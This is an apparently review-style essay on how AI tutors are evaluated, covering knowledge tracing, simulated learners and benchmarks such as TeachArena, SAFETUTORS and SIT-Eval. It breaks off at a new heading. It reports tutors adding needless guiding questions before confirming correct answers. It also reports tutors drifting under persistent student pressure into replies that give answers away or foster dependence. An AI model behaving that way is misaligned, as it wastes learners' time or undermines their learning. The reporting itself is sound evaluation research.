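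In one CoMTA dialogue, a student has to find the point Y on the segment from (−4, 6) to (6, −2) that is three times as far from one end as from the other. The student correctly calculates the segment's length, about 12.8, but then proposes dividing it by three instead of four, the total number of parts in a 3:1 ratio. LLMKT did well to give the first reply a higher chance of being correct, roughly 53% compared with about 33% for the second. However, its estimate of the student's mastery of dividing a segment in a given ratio had dropped from 0.62 to 0.35 after a correct reply, because the model recorded the greater difficulty of the second question as lower mastery.

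Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their model estimates the student's ability, θ, and the difficulty of the tutor's next question, d, and combines them:

chance of a correct reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − d))).

The model learns the scale α from the data. When α is 1, the chance of a correct answer is 50% if ability θ equals difficulty d, and 73% if θ is one unit higher than d. An easier question has a lower d, which raises the chance without any change in θ.

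Separating them improved AUC by only 0.36 points on QATD2k and 0.60 on MathDial. Huang and colleagues call the gains modest and put more weight on having interpretable estimates. Across skills, estimated difficulty correlates loosely (0.37) with the share of students who answered incorrectly.

The ability estimates deserve more suspicion. In a dialogue that Huang and colleagues present as typical, a student looks at a bar split into four boxes, with the label 15 spanning three of them. The student answers only one of five questions correctly, yet the ability estimate rises from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning with the tutor's support, but the model could equally have learned to raise its estimates as a dialogue goes on. At the end, the student still thinks that the 15 covers one box. A smooth upward curve agrees with theories of practice, but it isn't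 evidence that this student learned anything. LLMKT's estimates rise less consistently. Of the 15 most common skills in CoMTA, estimated mastery rose over a dialogue for five, fell for five and hardly moved for five.

### Why a good predictor may be a poor guide to teaching

González-Brenes and Huang (2015), in *Your model is predictive*, object to judging adaptive tutors by AUC and similar measures. They found no evidence in the literature that these measures are associated with better learning. They also point out that some models that fit past data predict that a student's chance of success stays flat or falls with practice. If such a model is right, students would be better off without the tutor, but AUC does not penalize the model for this.

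Their alternative measures effort, the number of problems the tutor would set before deciding to stop, and outcome, the share of problems the student gets right after that point. Both are necessary because a tutor could minimise effort by teaching nothing, or raise the outcome by drilling one skill for far too long.

One version of the method, called White, replays old records. Suppose the tutor stops once the predicted chance of a right answer reaches 60%. In the paper's example, the model already expects Alice to succeed, so her effort is zero. Bob gets one problem, answers it correctly and then stops. With the girl's numbers, the first prediction is 48%, so she would get a problem. A right answer would raise the prediction to 75% and end the practice, while a wrong one would lower it to 35% and the practice would continue.

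González-Brenes and Huang use predicted answers instead of estimated mastery to decide when a student can stop practicing. In one example, a student's estimated probability of mastery reaches nearly 100% after 15 problems. But the model's slip rate, the chance that a student who has mastered the skill still answers wrong, is 0.3, so the predicted chance of a right answer can never exceed 70%. A tutor that looked only at mastery would end practice for a student who is still expected to fail three problems in ten.

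Effort and outcome are closer than AUC to what a school cares about, but White still depends on records of past practice. Alice was still practising when she gave her later answers. If the tutor being evaluated would have given her no practice problems, its score still includes whatever she learned from the practice it would have withheld, so a tutor that stops too early could look better than it is.

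This limitation applies to all records of this kind, which contain only what happened after the help a student actually received. In ASSISTments, a wrong answer triggers the smaller questions, so the students who get that help are mostly those who were struggling. They may well do worse later than other students, even if the help was excellent, and someone who naively compared the two groups could conclude that help harms learning. Working out how the same student would have done without the help requires either strong assumptions or an experiment.

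If a tutoring system's student model decides which questions a learner gets, the records will be full of questions that the model rated as suitable. Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek used simulated students to show that this kind of feedback loop, between a student model and the data that researchers evaluate it on, can hide important differences between models.

Even a perfect estimate of mastery doesn't determine what help a learner needs. A mastery of 0.22 for exchanging a ten fits the girl, but it also fits a child who borrows and forgets to reduce the tens. The girl needs to see that a ten can turn into ones, while the other child mainly needs to keep track of a step. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose a learning path when a learner's state is fully known, and Chen and colleagues include learners in TeachArena who have identical scores but need opposite responses.

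Knowledge tracing's estimate for each component is a reasonable basis for choosing the next problem, which VanLehn calls the outer loop. A school trial by Chung and colleagues found that adapting the sequence of practice helped, and Vanacore and colleagues want conversational tutors to keep knowledge tracing from the older systems for similar reasons. These estimates are much less useful for deciding what to say about a particular wrong answer.

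### Giving the information to a language model

A language model might close this gap, since it can read both the learner's actual mistakes and an estimate. Few researchers have built tutors that do so. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 20 had an explicit model of the learner's state, and 14 of those used it to choose later help. Nine combined these two steps with an explicit teaching policy and a measured result for the learner or the task.

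*Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* (Borchers and Shou, 2025) tested whether the information changes what the model does. Ten children used Lynnette, a tutoring system for linear equations, while a parent helped. The researchers took 75 moments of about 30 seconds each from the logs and asked a model to suggest messages the parent could send.

The full prompt contained the problem, the chat and five other items: the child's correct steps, the wrong steps, the hints on display, the next step that Lynnette suggested and the knowledge components involved. Borchers and Shou made five more versions of each prompt, each leaving out one of those five items. Three models answered all six versions for each of the 75 situations, which gave 1,350 responses. A separate model turned each response into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that responses with similar meanings had similar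 lists.

If a model was using the information, removing it should change the response. The researchers measured the average distance between responses with and without each item and compared it with the distance after randomly shuffling the two sets together. A positive number in the table means that the distance was larger than after shuffling, and a number above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

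| Information removed | Llama3-8B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | −1.86 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| Wrong steps | −1.21 | 2.36 | 0.33 |
| Suggested next step | −0.75 | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Hints | −1.97 | −1.88 | −2.16 |
| Knowledge components | −2.00 | −1.37 | −1.90 |

Only Llama3-70B's responses changed significantly, and only when the child's wrong steps were removed. Borchers and Shou conclude that the models barely reproduced the adaptivity of older tutoring systems and that tutoring based on the models was unlikely to produce the same learning benefits as those systems.

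That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Shuffling mixes responses from all 75 situations, so it mostly pairs messages about different equations and different children. Two responses to the same situation will be more alike than that, which probably explains why most of the numbers are negative. A model could sensibly change its advice after learning of a mistake and still fail, because the change was smaller than the difference between responses to two unrelated problems. The one positive result out of fifteen could be chance. The distance also doesn't measure whether a change improved the response.

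The sample responses are more persuasive. One child is stuck on 4x − 2 = 6 and has opened several hints. Llama3-8B suggests asking what the child thinks the next step should be, which would fit any equation, while GPT-4o mentions cancelling the constant before dividing. Yet a program that scores tutors' messages rated Llama3-8B highest for handling errors, at 68%, against 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. The margins of error are over ten points each way, but the order is consistent with MathTutorBench, where the smallest model's replies also scored well. Only 35% of the time did Llama3-8B give the three suggestions the prompt asked for, and some of its output was gibberish.

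All three models date from 2024, and the study covers ten families and one topic. Its basic method, changing what the tutor knows about the learner and checking whether the help changes, is still right. A sharper version would replace the information instead of deleting it. Both prompts could include the girl's answer, 52 − 17 = 45, but the tutor would be told in one that she reverses digits and in the other that she forgets to reduce the tens. Teachers could then judge whether each hint suited the child described.

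LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, uses much longer histories and newer models. According to *RegulaTutor* (2026), a study built on it, LongTutor has 1,000 human-annotated cases, each with a history of 199 records. It separately scores finding the relevant past evidence, diagnosing the learner's current state and adapting the teaching to that state. For the girl, a tutor would have to find the few subtractions where the bottom digit was larger, among 199 records that might mostly concern something else, then infer her rule and write help that addresses it. Separate scores make it possible to see which step went wrong, which a rating of the final message alone would not.

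Liang and colleagues tested their OmniEdu models and several others on LongTutor. Their 27-billion-parameter model had the best average teaching score, 3.02 on the benchmark's own scale, although Claude Opus 5 was better at finding evidence. Every model had difficulty diagnosing learners. The 27-billion-parameter model was the most accurate at 54.04%, and the 9-billion-parameter OmniEdu model was second at 53.55%, so tripling the model's size added about half a percentage point.

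A tutor working with the girl could resolve an uncertain diagnosis by giving her one more problem, but a fixed history of 199 records contains her answer to such a problem only if she had already attempted one.

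## Simulated lessons

To test whether a tutor asks good questions and uses the replies, researchers need a learner who can respond to new questions, which a set of recorded answers can't do. This is often a simulated learner, a language model that plays the student. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 14 used one.

### How a simulated lesson runs

To turn the girl who writes 52 − 17 = 45 into a simulated learner, a test designer would first write her profile. It would list what she can do (single-digit facts, lining up columns), what she doesn't understand (that a ten can be exchanged for ten ones), the errors she should therefore make (46 for 63 − 29) and her mood (quite happy with her method). The designer would also set aside a problem, such as 304 − 126, to check transfer, and would hide both the profile and this problem from the tutor.

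The lesson then repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads the profile and the conversation so far and writes the girl's next message.
2. A checker, also a language model, compares the message with the profile. If she exchanges a ten correctly before anyone has taught her to, the checker rejects the message and the learner model writes another.
3. A further model records any change in her knowledge, her habit of checking her own work, or her mood.
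4. The tutor reads the accepted message and replies.

When the lesson ends, AI judges score the tutor's separate messages, the lesson as a whole and the change in the learner.

Chen and colleagues use simulated lessons in the tutoring part of TeachArena, which has 100 tasks in 13 disciplines. The benchmark's other parts cover teachers' decisions and work in school software. Sixty-four of the tutoring tasks start from misconceptions in open teaching materials and MathDial conversations. The other 36 start from harder problems, including exam items from MATH and MMLU-Pro, so an exam question becomes the subject of a lesson. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max plays every learner. Unlike the pre-written students in KMP-Bench, this learner reacts to the tutor, so a poor hint can cause confusion that the tutor then has to deal with.

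### Six kinds of learner

Each task pairs one problem with one of six learner profiles. The last column below gives the average score, from 0 to 1, of the 17 models that Chen and colleagues tested as tutors.

| Profile | Tasks | What the learner is like | What the tutor should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated novice | 18 | Curious, knows little | Build on what is right and leave the deciding step to the learner | 0.768 |
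| Brittle expert | 15 | Fluent and confident, with one gap | Unsettle the faulty rule without reteaching the rest | 0.764 |
| Deep learner | 19 | Self-directed, wants to know why | Offer depth and skip the small steps | 0.760 |
| Anxious achiever | 13 | Well prepared, loses confidence quickly | Reassure without taking over the thinking | 0.753 |
| Disengaged learner | 17 | Gives up easily, sees little point | Find a reason to start, then check for substance | 0.736 |
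| Strategic surface learner | 18 | Wants the shortest way to the answer | Keep each step small but insist on an explanation | 0.702 |

Chen and colleagues present the profiles as test conditions, not as natural types of student. The girl would be closest to the brittle expert, because she is confident and mostly right.

### How the points add up

The score for a lesson is

score = 0.35 × messages + 0.16 × pattern of help + 0.24 × whole lesson + 0.25 × learner change.

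The message part grades each tutor turn on criteria such as correctness, fit to what the learner has just written, and how much it reveals. For the pattern-of-help part, a program checks those grades to see, for example, whether support rose after failures and fell after successes. For the whole-lesson part, judges read the complete dialogue and decide whether the tutor met the obligations of that task. The learner-change part is half knowledge, a quarter self-monitoring, and a quarter mood and engagement. If one of the four parts doesn't apply to a lesson, the others share its weight.

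The learner gets less credit for showing mastery just after the tutor has helped. Mastery counts for 0.20 of its normal value if the tutor has set out the complete reasoning in the same exchange, and 0.70 after partial help. If the girl wrote 35 straight after a tutor had told her to swap a ten and given her 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, she would get a fifth of the credit. If she had worked it out from the sticks of ten, she would get about 70%.

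This rule has a modest effect on the total score. Knowledge is half of a component worth a quarter of the total, so it counts for one-eighth. If the discount falls only on knowledge, a tutor that tells the learner everything loses 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10 of the total. The judges would also mark down the revealing messages, but a tutor could still talk too much and get a respectable score.

Three-quarters of the score is based on the tutor's conduct, so the score is mostly E2 evidence on Adak and colleagues' scale. The remaining quarter resembles E3 evidence because it is based on what happened after the tutor's messages, although the learner is simulated.

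Chen and colleagues also record a transfer check in 86 tasks. In each, the same weak model first tries a question without help. If it fails, it reads the tutoring conversation and tries a different question on the same skill. This check doesn't count toward the score, which seems wise, because a transcript in which the tutor spells out the method might well help the weak model more than one in which the learner slowly works it out.

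### A lesson about a medical test

In one task, a first-year statistics student has calculated a 99% chance that a person who tests positive for a disease has it. One person in a hundred has the disease, and the test detects 99% of those who have it and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't.

She has confused the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. Counting people makes the difference visible. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 495 of them test positive too. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore

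99 ÷ (99 + 495) = 99 ÷ 594 = 1/6, or about 17%.

In a lesson that Chen and colleagues describe, the simulated student's profile makes her anxious, and she will abandon even a correct idea if the tutor sounds doubtful. She opened by asking the tutor to confirm that she did the problem right. The tutor first calmed her, then pointed out that the chance of testing positive if you have the disease differs from the chance of having the disease if you test positive. It asked her to count true and false positives among 100 people, and she worked out 0.167. The tutor replied that this meant most positive results were false. She later redid the calculation for a disease that half the population has, got about 95%, and explained that she had ignored how rare the original disease was. The tutor did not give her a problem from any other setting before the lesson ended.

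The judges credited the tutor's opening, which calmed the learner without confirming her answer and left the counting to her. They marked down the remark about false positives because, although correct, it gave her a conclusion she should have drawn from her own number. For the lesson as a whole, they credited the tutor for moving from reassurance to counting to lighter help, but faulted it for supplying part of the explanation the learner should have worked out and for never testing transfer. The learner earned credit for the calculation, for the second case and for moving from asking for approval to explaining, but earned less when she reused the tutor's phrases.

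An exam-style score would record only that the student reached 1/6. A reply benchmark could have caught the tutor's remark about false positives if its dialogue stopped at that point, but only the complete lesson shows that the tutor never set a transfer problem. The judges were arguably strict about the remark. Many good teachers would sum up in one sentence after a nervous student had done the calculation herself, and some of them would dispute the benchmark's preference for leaving that sentence to her.

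In a task about kidney stones, two tutors handled the same learner differently. Treatment A has the higher cure rate for both small and large stones. When the groups are pooled, B has the higher rate, with 289 of 350 patients cured (82.6%) against 273 of 350 for A (78.0%), because the two treatments went to different mixes of patients. The learner recommends A, which is defensible, but believes that a treatment with the higher cure rate in every group must also have the higher rate overall. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the learner to pool the counts, so that the reversal came as a surprise, and then asked for the reason. GPT-5.5-pro explained the unequal mix of patients in its first message. Everything it wrote was correct, but the learner only had to agree.

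### What 17 models scored

The scores ran from 0.683 for Qwen3-Max to 0.773 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fifteen of the 17 models scored between 0.729 and 0.773, and their order doesn't closely follow general ability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, scored 0.748, ahead of GPT-5.5-pro at 0.739. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure how much a model's score varies, and they advise treating small differences as near ties. Every lesson earns partial credit, so a score of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of the lessons succeeded.

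The results show little sign that Alibaba's models had an advantage as tutors, even though Alibaba's Qwen team helped build the benchmark and its Qwen3-Max model plays the learners. Qwen3.7-Max came third, and Qwen3-Max came last.

Scores depended more on the type of learner than on the choice among most of the tutors. Lessons with the strategic surface learner averaged 0.702, against 0.757 for the other five profiles. Chen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.078 for this gap of 0.055. Fifteen of the 17 models scored lowest with this profile, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest with the disengaged learner.

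One such learner has to integrate x(x² + 1)³ from 0 to 2. The learner substitutes u = x² + 1 and correctly gets u⁴/8, but then plugs in the old limits, 0 and 2, and reports 2. The limits for u are 1 and 5, which give (625 − 1)/8 = 78. The learner asks for a quick fix. A tutor that replies "use 1 and 5" corrects this answer but leaves the learner just as likely to make the mistake on the next integral. Asking which variable the limits 0 and 2 belong to takes one more message but addresses the cause.

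Chen and colleagues think assistants have trouble with shortcut-seekers because developers train assistants to resolve requests quickly. That seems likely, and the chats that Neagu and colleagues examined suggest that real students often seek shortcuts too. But TeachArena pairs each problem with only one student profile, so the problems given to shortcut-seekers may be harder. Running the same problem with all six profiles would separate the two explanations.

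### When the student keeps pushing

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku et al., 2026) tests how tutors behave when a student presses them over several turns. It counts a reply as harmful if it undermines learning, even when the reply is polite and accurate. If a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a safe tutor would suggest putting 2 back into the equation, while an unsafe tutor would say that x is 5 and write out each step. The benchmark sorts these harms into 11 categories and covers mathematics, physics and chemistry.

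The benchmark has 3,135 single messages from students and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. A language model wrote the student's side of each conversation in advance. Each conversation starts with an ordinary problem and gradually moves toward one kind of harm. Ten open-weight models and GPT-5 mini acted as tutors, and three AI judges voted on each output.

Average harm was higher in the long conversations by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. The biggest change was in what Hazra and colleagues call pedagogical harm, which rose from 17.7% to 77.8%. Despite its name, this category covers the student's relationship with the tutor, including excessive trust, dependence and emotional attachment, rather than teaching in general. False or misleading content fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. Longer conversations apparently give models more context for explaining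 the science but weaken their restraint.

The ranking of tutors also changed. In physics, GPT-5 mini had by far the lowest harm rate on single messages, averaging about 34% over the 11 categories, so a developer choosing a physics tutor by its single replies would have picked it. In the long conversations its average was 74%, and six of the ten open-weight models had lower rates.

Hazra and colleagues wrote both sets of messages to invite harmful replies, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary pupil would receive one. The long conversations also differ from the single messages in pressure as well as length, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of a persistent student. And because the student's lines were fixed in advance, the conversations are poor evidence about learning. The judges found that even the best tutors reduced the student's misconception in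 only about a quarter of the conversations, but a student whose messages don't depend on the tutor's replies has little chance to show improvement.

### Nine things a student might do

Most real conversations contain few awkward moments, so a test based on natural dialogue would need to be huge to cover them. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using a language model to play a student working on GSM8K problems. At each turn, a program picks one of nine actions with equal probability for the student to carry out. The student may give a vague answer, get confused about one point, be completely stuck, change the subject, express a feeling, press for the answer, take a right step, take a wrong step or finish the problem.

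Professional teaching specialists helped write 12 rules for good tutoring, such as not solving the problem for the student and asking what an ambiguous message means. An AI judge checks each of the tutor's replies against only the rules that apply to the student's latest action. The judge agreed with the known answer 84.4% of the time on test dialogues that the researchers built to evaluate it. General-purpose models tutored once with a short prompt and once with a prompt containing all 12 rules. The figures below are the share of applicable rules that the tutor followed.

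| Tutor | All rules | Socratic questioning | Clarifying ambiguity | Emotional support | Closing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules in prompt | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, short prompt | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, rules in prompt | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
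| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Claude with the short prompt almost never asked what a vague message meant, and Gemini with the rules handled the end of a problem badly. Both scored 0.73 overall, so a buyer who saw only that score would think they were equally good.

Most of the tutors handled ambiguity poorly. Eleven of the 14 combinations of model and prompt asked for clarification in at most 13% of the cases where they should have. Even Claude's 47% was partly luck, since it averaged 38% over five further runs. The tutors that replied to Pat's dessert problem in the BEA competition had the same weakness.

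Putting the rules in the prompt raised the overall score of four of the five general models. GPT-5 was the exception, mainly because it returned empty messages in 265 of 650 turns. Claude was both the judge and the leading tutor, so Mussabayev and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the top two tutors again, and Claude stayed ahead.

Because the simulated student's actions are drawn at random, it can solve a step, wander off the subject and then say it is completely confused, which is not how a child behaves. Its next action also doesn't depend on how good the last hint was, so better help doesn't lead to more progress. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked how natural these dialogues are, and that the benchmark measures whether tutors follow rules, not whether students learn.

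*PEBBLE*, another test with simulated students, grades every tutor turn on five aspects: scaffolding, diagnostic questions, repair of misconceptions, support for the student's self-monitoring, and emotional support. It subtracts points for too much help. Eight models each gave 240 short text lessons in four science and mathematics domains. They scored close to the maximum on emotional support and monitoring, and clearly lower on diagnosis and repair. The emotional support results agree with SIT-Eval's, although the two tests use different students and rules. The girl would probably get a friendly tutor that praises her neat columns but never finds out why she wrote 45.

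### Sounding like a student

All of these results depend on how realistic the simulated student is. It can talk like a real student, make the same mistakes, and respond to help in the same way, but it may do any of these without the others.

In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored sixth-graders simulated by GPT-3.5 in MathDial, averaging about 35 conversations each. Ten of the 12 found the simulated students rather attentive, and eight noticed little emotion. When the teachers described their own confused pupils, they mostly mentioned frustration, fear and embarrassment. One recalled that no simulated student ever gave up, because "there was always a reattempt". The simulated students also wrote long, technical sentences with too many formulas, and some asked no questions of their own.

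The simulated students produced 68% of the words in the MathDial conversations, while students in transcripts of real lessons produced between 12% and 34%. The comparison is loose because the real lessons were mathematics classes and one-to-one language tutoring, but the gap is large.

When the MathDial teachers first held the conversations, they rated 79% of them as typical of a sixth-grader, and in the interviews they found the mathematical confusions fairly realistic. Two-thirds of the interviewed teachers had seen the artificial student lose track of the conversation, and just as many said that real pupils do so all the time. The conversations rated as untypical were longer than the typical ones (16 turns against 12) and resolved the student's confusion less often (43% against 83%). The teachers' sense of what is realistic may therefore partly reflect how well the student cooperated.

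Models much newer than GPT-3.5 may not be better stand-ins for children, even though they surely portray children more convincingly. Martynova and colleagues mention a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each played a one-year-old, and GPT-4 got more of the logic questions right.

### Making a student's mistakes

A language model that plays a pupil who can't subtract has to behave as if it couldn't subtract either. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, compared models with pupils in different school grades. Without guidance, strong models beat the average pupil in every grade. Telling the models to answer at a particular grade level changed the results, but no combination of model and prompt matched real pupils across all subjects and grades.

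*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of simulated and real students in dialogue. It uses real chats between human tutors and middle-school students on the maths platform Eedi. At each point where a student had written something, a simulated student received the conversation so far and wrote its own message, which the researchers compared with the real one. In the table, an act is the kind of message, such as giving an answer, asking for information or just acknowledging the tutor.

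| How the student was simulated | Same act | Same correctness | Same error, where the real student erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, given the student's personality traits | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how its replies would be scored | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of what the student did | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
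| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real student messages | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| The same Llama model, trained further on the measures | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

The prompted students match real students on correctness mainly because they nearly always answer correctly, as most real students do. They rarely make the mistake the real student made. Even GPT-4.1, given a summary of the whole conversation that included how the student behaved, repeated the error less than a fifth of the time. The simple prompt is almost the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, with a different model, to simulate students when training their tutor.

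Small models trained on real messages copy students' habits better. Real students wrote about four words at a time, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven when given an example dialogue to imitate, and the Llama model with both rounds of training wrote about two. When a tutor offered to leave a student to enter the answer, the real student replied "yes", while GPT-5 mini thanked the tutor and announced which option it would pick. However, the trained models' students all sound alike, whereas real students include talkative, terse and persistently helpless ones.

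Expecting a simulated student to match a particular student's words, or even errors, is a harsh standard, because the same student wouldn't write the same things in two sessions with the same tutor. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a perfect simulator would score. Overall patterns are more informative. Language models prompted to act as students ask for information and answer correctly too often, and they acknowledge the tutor or go off topic too rarely. The data cover one platform and one subject.

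TeachArena's design may avoid some of this, because the profile specifies the errors in advance and the checker rejects replies that don't fit. But the checker can only make the simulated girl follow the profile the designers wrote, and that profile may still be wrong about what real girls like her do next.

### Responding to help

Comparing tutors requires a simulated learner that improves when the help is good and stays confused when it isn't. Suppose a tutor suggests the adding check, 45 + 17. A real child may get 62, decide that she added wrongly and keep her answer. A language model can infer where the hint leads and may immediately say that it forgot to exchange a ten. Teachers in Martynova and colleagues' study described something similar. The artificial students' knowledge sometimes made huge jumps, and some students dropped their whole approach as soon as the teacher disagreed, whereas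 real pupils often defend a wrong answer.

Adak and colleagues list several flaws in simulated learners. A simulated learner can fake its confusion, reveal its real competence, or give away its profile, as the girl would if she began by saying that she always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. It can learn at an unrealistic speed. The learner and the judge can also share a model's preferences, so that the learner responds to the style the judge favors. Adak and colleagues argue that each flaw makes the tutor look better than it is. That is probably right for cooperative students like those in MathDial, but the scripted students in SAFETUTORS make the tutor look worse, because no tutoring can help them.

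Scarlatos and colleagues try to measure learning. They use a knowledge-tracing model to estimate how much a real or simulated student's mastery changes after each message, and the trained simulated students come closer to the real pattern than the prompted ones. But a tracing model of this kind reached an AUC of only 0.65 on the same collection of chats, so its estimates of real students are rough. The comparison also covers one turn at a time, always after the human tutor's actual message, so it can't show how the simulated student would have reacted to a worse hint.

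Researchers could test this by giving real children who make the girl's error either the adding check or a full explanation, chosen at random, and then a new problem such as 63 − 29. They would do the same with simulated children. If the explanation helped the simulated children more and the adding check helped the real ones more, a tutor tuned on simulated children would learn to favor the less helpful response.

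*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, 2025) approximates lessons at lower cost by placing AI agents inside existing tutoring systems that researchers have already refined in classrooms. It covers 223 tutor domains and includes the Apprentice Tutors system from which Gupta and colleagues took their algebra problems. When an agent acts as the tutor, researchers can compare its hints and its marking of each step with the system's own. An agent can also act as a student and learn from the system's instruction, and researchers can then compare its mistakes and rate of improvement with those of real students. These older systems give a fairly narrow range of help, so a simulated student that improves realistically on their hints might still respond unrealistically to open-ended conversation.

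How much realism a test needs depends on the claim it supports. SIT-Eval found that tutors seldom ask what a vague message means, and showing this only requires the simulated student to send a vague message that a child could plausibly have written. Most of these objections therefore don't undermine that finding, or the finding that GPT-5 mini becomes less careful under pressure. The quarter of TeachArena's score that measures learner change requires a much more realistic student, because it treats the simulated learner's progress as a result of the teaching.

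Longer tests need more accurate simulated learners, because small errors in the learner can add up. In EduClaw-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that Adak and colleagues describe, the tutor works repeatedly with one simulated learner, so researchers can study memory and decisions that build on earlier sessions. A simulated child who gives up a mistaken rule too easily in the first lesson starts every later lesson ahead of a real child.

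## Teacher decisions and course work

Test designers can avoid simulating learners by giving a model a written record of what a learner did and asking what a teacher should do next. A single reply rarely shows whether a tutor can make this decision well, because the right reply depends on the learner's history. "Try the next one on your own" is good teaching when a child has almost mastered a skill, but it neglects a child who has failed five times.

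Schools and universities also use AI systems for work outside the tutoring chat. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026) describes CVTutor, a system with separate agents for answering students' questions and grading their assignments. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a university course in which AI agents draft the weekly learning sheets and tests and do a first round of marking. An instructor reviews every draft before students get it. If an agent like these wrongly attributes the girl's answer of 52 − 17 = 45 to carelessness, that misdiagnosis could affect her grade, the next quiz for the whole class or a message to her parents.

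### Judgment with the evidence supplied

The judgment part of TeachArena has 117 tasks. Each prompt contains all the evidence, so the model doesn't have to hold a conversation or use any software. Chen and colleagues took 26 tasks from MathDial, 17 from MathTutorBench and 22 from open teaching materials and published research. They wrote the other 52 themselves, using invented course data or findings from the literature. For each task, they first fixed the conclusion that a competent teacher should reach, then wrote the situation around it and included a tempting wrong answer.

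One of these tasks could describe a girl who has answered eight subtraction problems. The two that need no exchange of a ten are right and the other six are wrong. The rule "take the smaller digit from the larger" reproduces all eight answers. Carelessness wouldn't explain why the errors fall exactly where a column needs an extra ten, and trouble with zeros wouldn't explain the three wrong answers to problems without a zero. Chen and colleagues require the model to state the rule, cite the two correct answers as evidence for it, reject the explanation about zeros and propose teaching that addresses the faulty step. Saying that she has "a borrowing problem" is too vague, because that would also fit a child who borrows but forgets to reduce the tens.

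An answer needs both the right decision and a valid reason. In 100 of the tasks, a program checks the decision against a known answer and AI judges check the reasoning. The score is then

score = 0.55 × decision + 0.45 × reasoning,

but it falls to 0 if either part is 0. A model that picks the right decision and meets three of five equally weighted checks on its reasoning would get 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82. A lucky guess without a valid reason gets nothing, and neither does a fluent explanation of the wrong decision. The judges alone score the other 17 tasks.

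### Leo and Tom

Leo and Tom have both scored 3 out of 10 on the same material in the same session. Leo now spends up to 71 seconds on a question. He has retried and failed five times, and he changes nothing after getting help. Tom works at a steady pace, seeks help unprompted and has corrected his own mistakes three times. The questions are above his level, and he got none of them right on his first attempt.

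Leo's and Tom's scores suggest treating them alike, but their records support opposite decisions. Leo needs someone to step in and help him past the difficulty, while Tom should keep the hard questions because he is making progress on them without much help. The full task includes more learners, one of whom is quickly losing interest and needs a greater challenge or more relevant work. A model fails the task if it recommends the same thing for everyone, such as more practice.

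Research on learning gives some support to both decisions. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises work showing that getting stuck is productive only when the student gets past it. Otherwise it can turn into wheel-spinning, in which a student practises at length without mastering the skill. In support of Tom's decision, *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites evidence that help given too early can remove the struggle that would have produced learning. Researchers call the problem of weighing these two risks the assistance dilemma.

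Language models seem to find Tom's side of the dilemma harder when they have to act on it. *MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) gave nine open models a maths problem and part of a coaching dialogue, and had them choose the coach's next move from a list of 11, one of which was to stay silent. Silence was the marked answer on 41.7% of turns, but the models chose it on only 6.6% of those turns. The most accurate model picked the marked move 29.6% to 43.2% of the time, depending on the problem set, so a program that always stayed silent would have done about as well. GPT-5.1 wrote both the dialogues and the plans that determine the marked moves, and a brief "keep going" might often be just as good as silence, but 6.6% is still very low. *DICE* (2026) describes a similar fault in simulated lessons, where a tutor asked three more guiding questions before confirming an answer that was already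 correct.

The 17 models in TeachArena averaged 0.893 on the judgment tasks. The newest were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Some older models were already close to the maximum score. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 49 of the 50 judgment tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark.

Models score high partly because someone has already picked out the evidence that matters, as in the Chilean exam for teachers. On LongTutor, the model has to find that evidence in a long history, and the most accurate model Liang and colleagues tested diagnosed learners correctly only 54% of the time. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, but the gap is large enough that having to find the evidence probably explains part of it.

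### Students who refuse or give up

*TutorCaseBench*, published in October 2026, tests how a model would respond to students who push the worksheet away. Its criteria come from what teachers did with real students.

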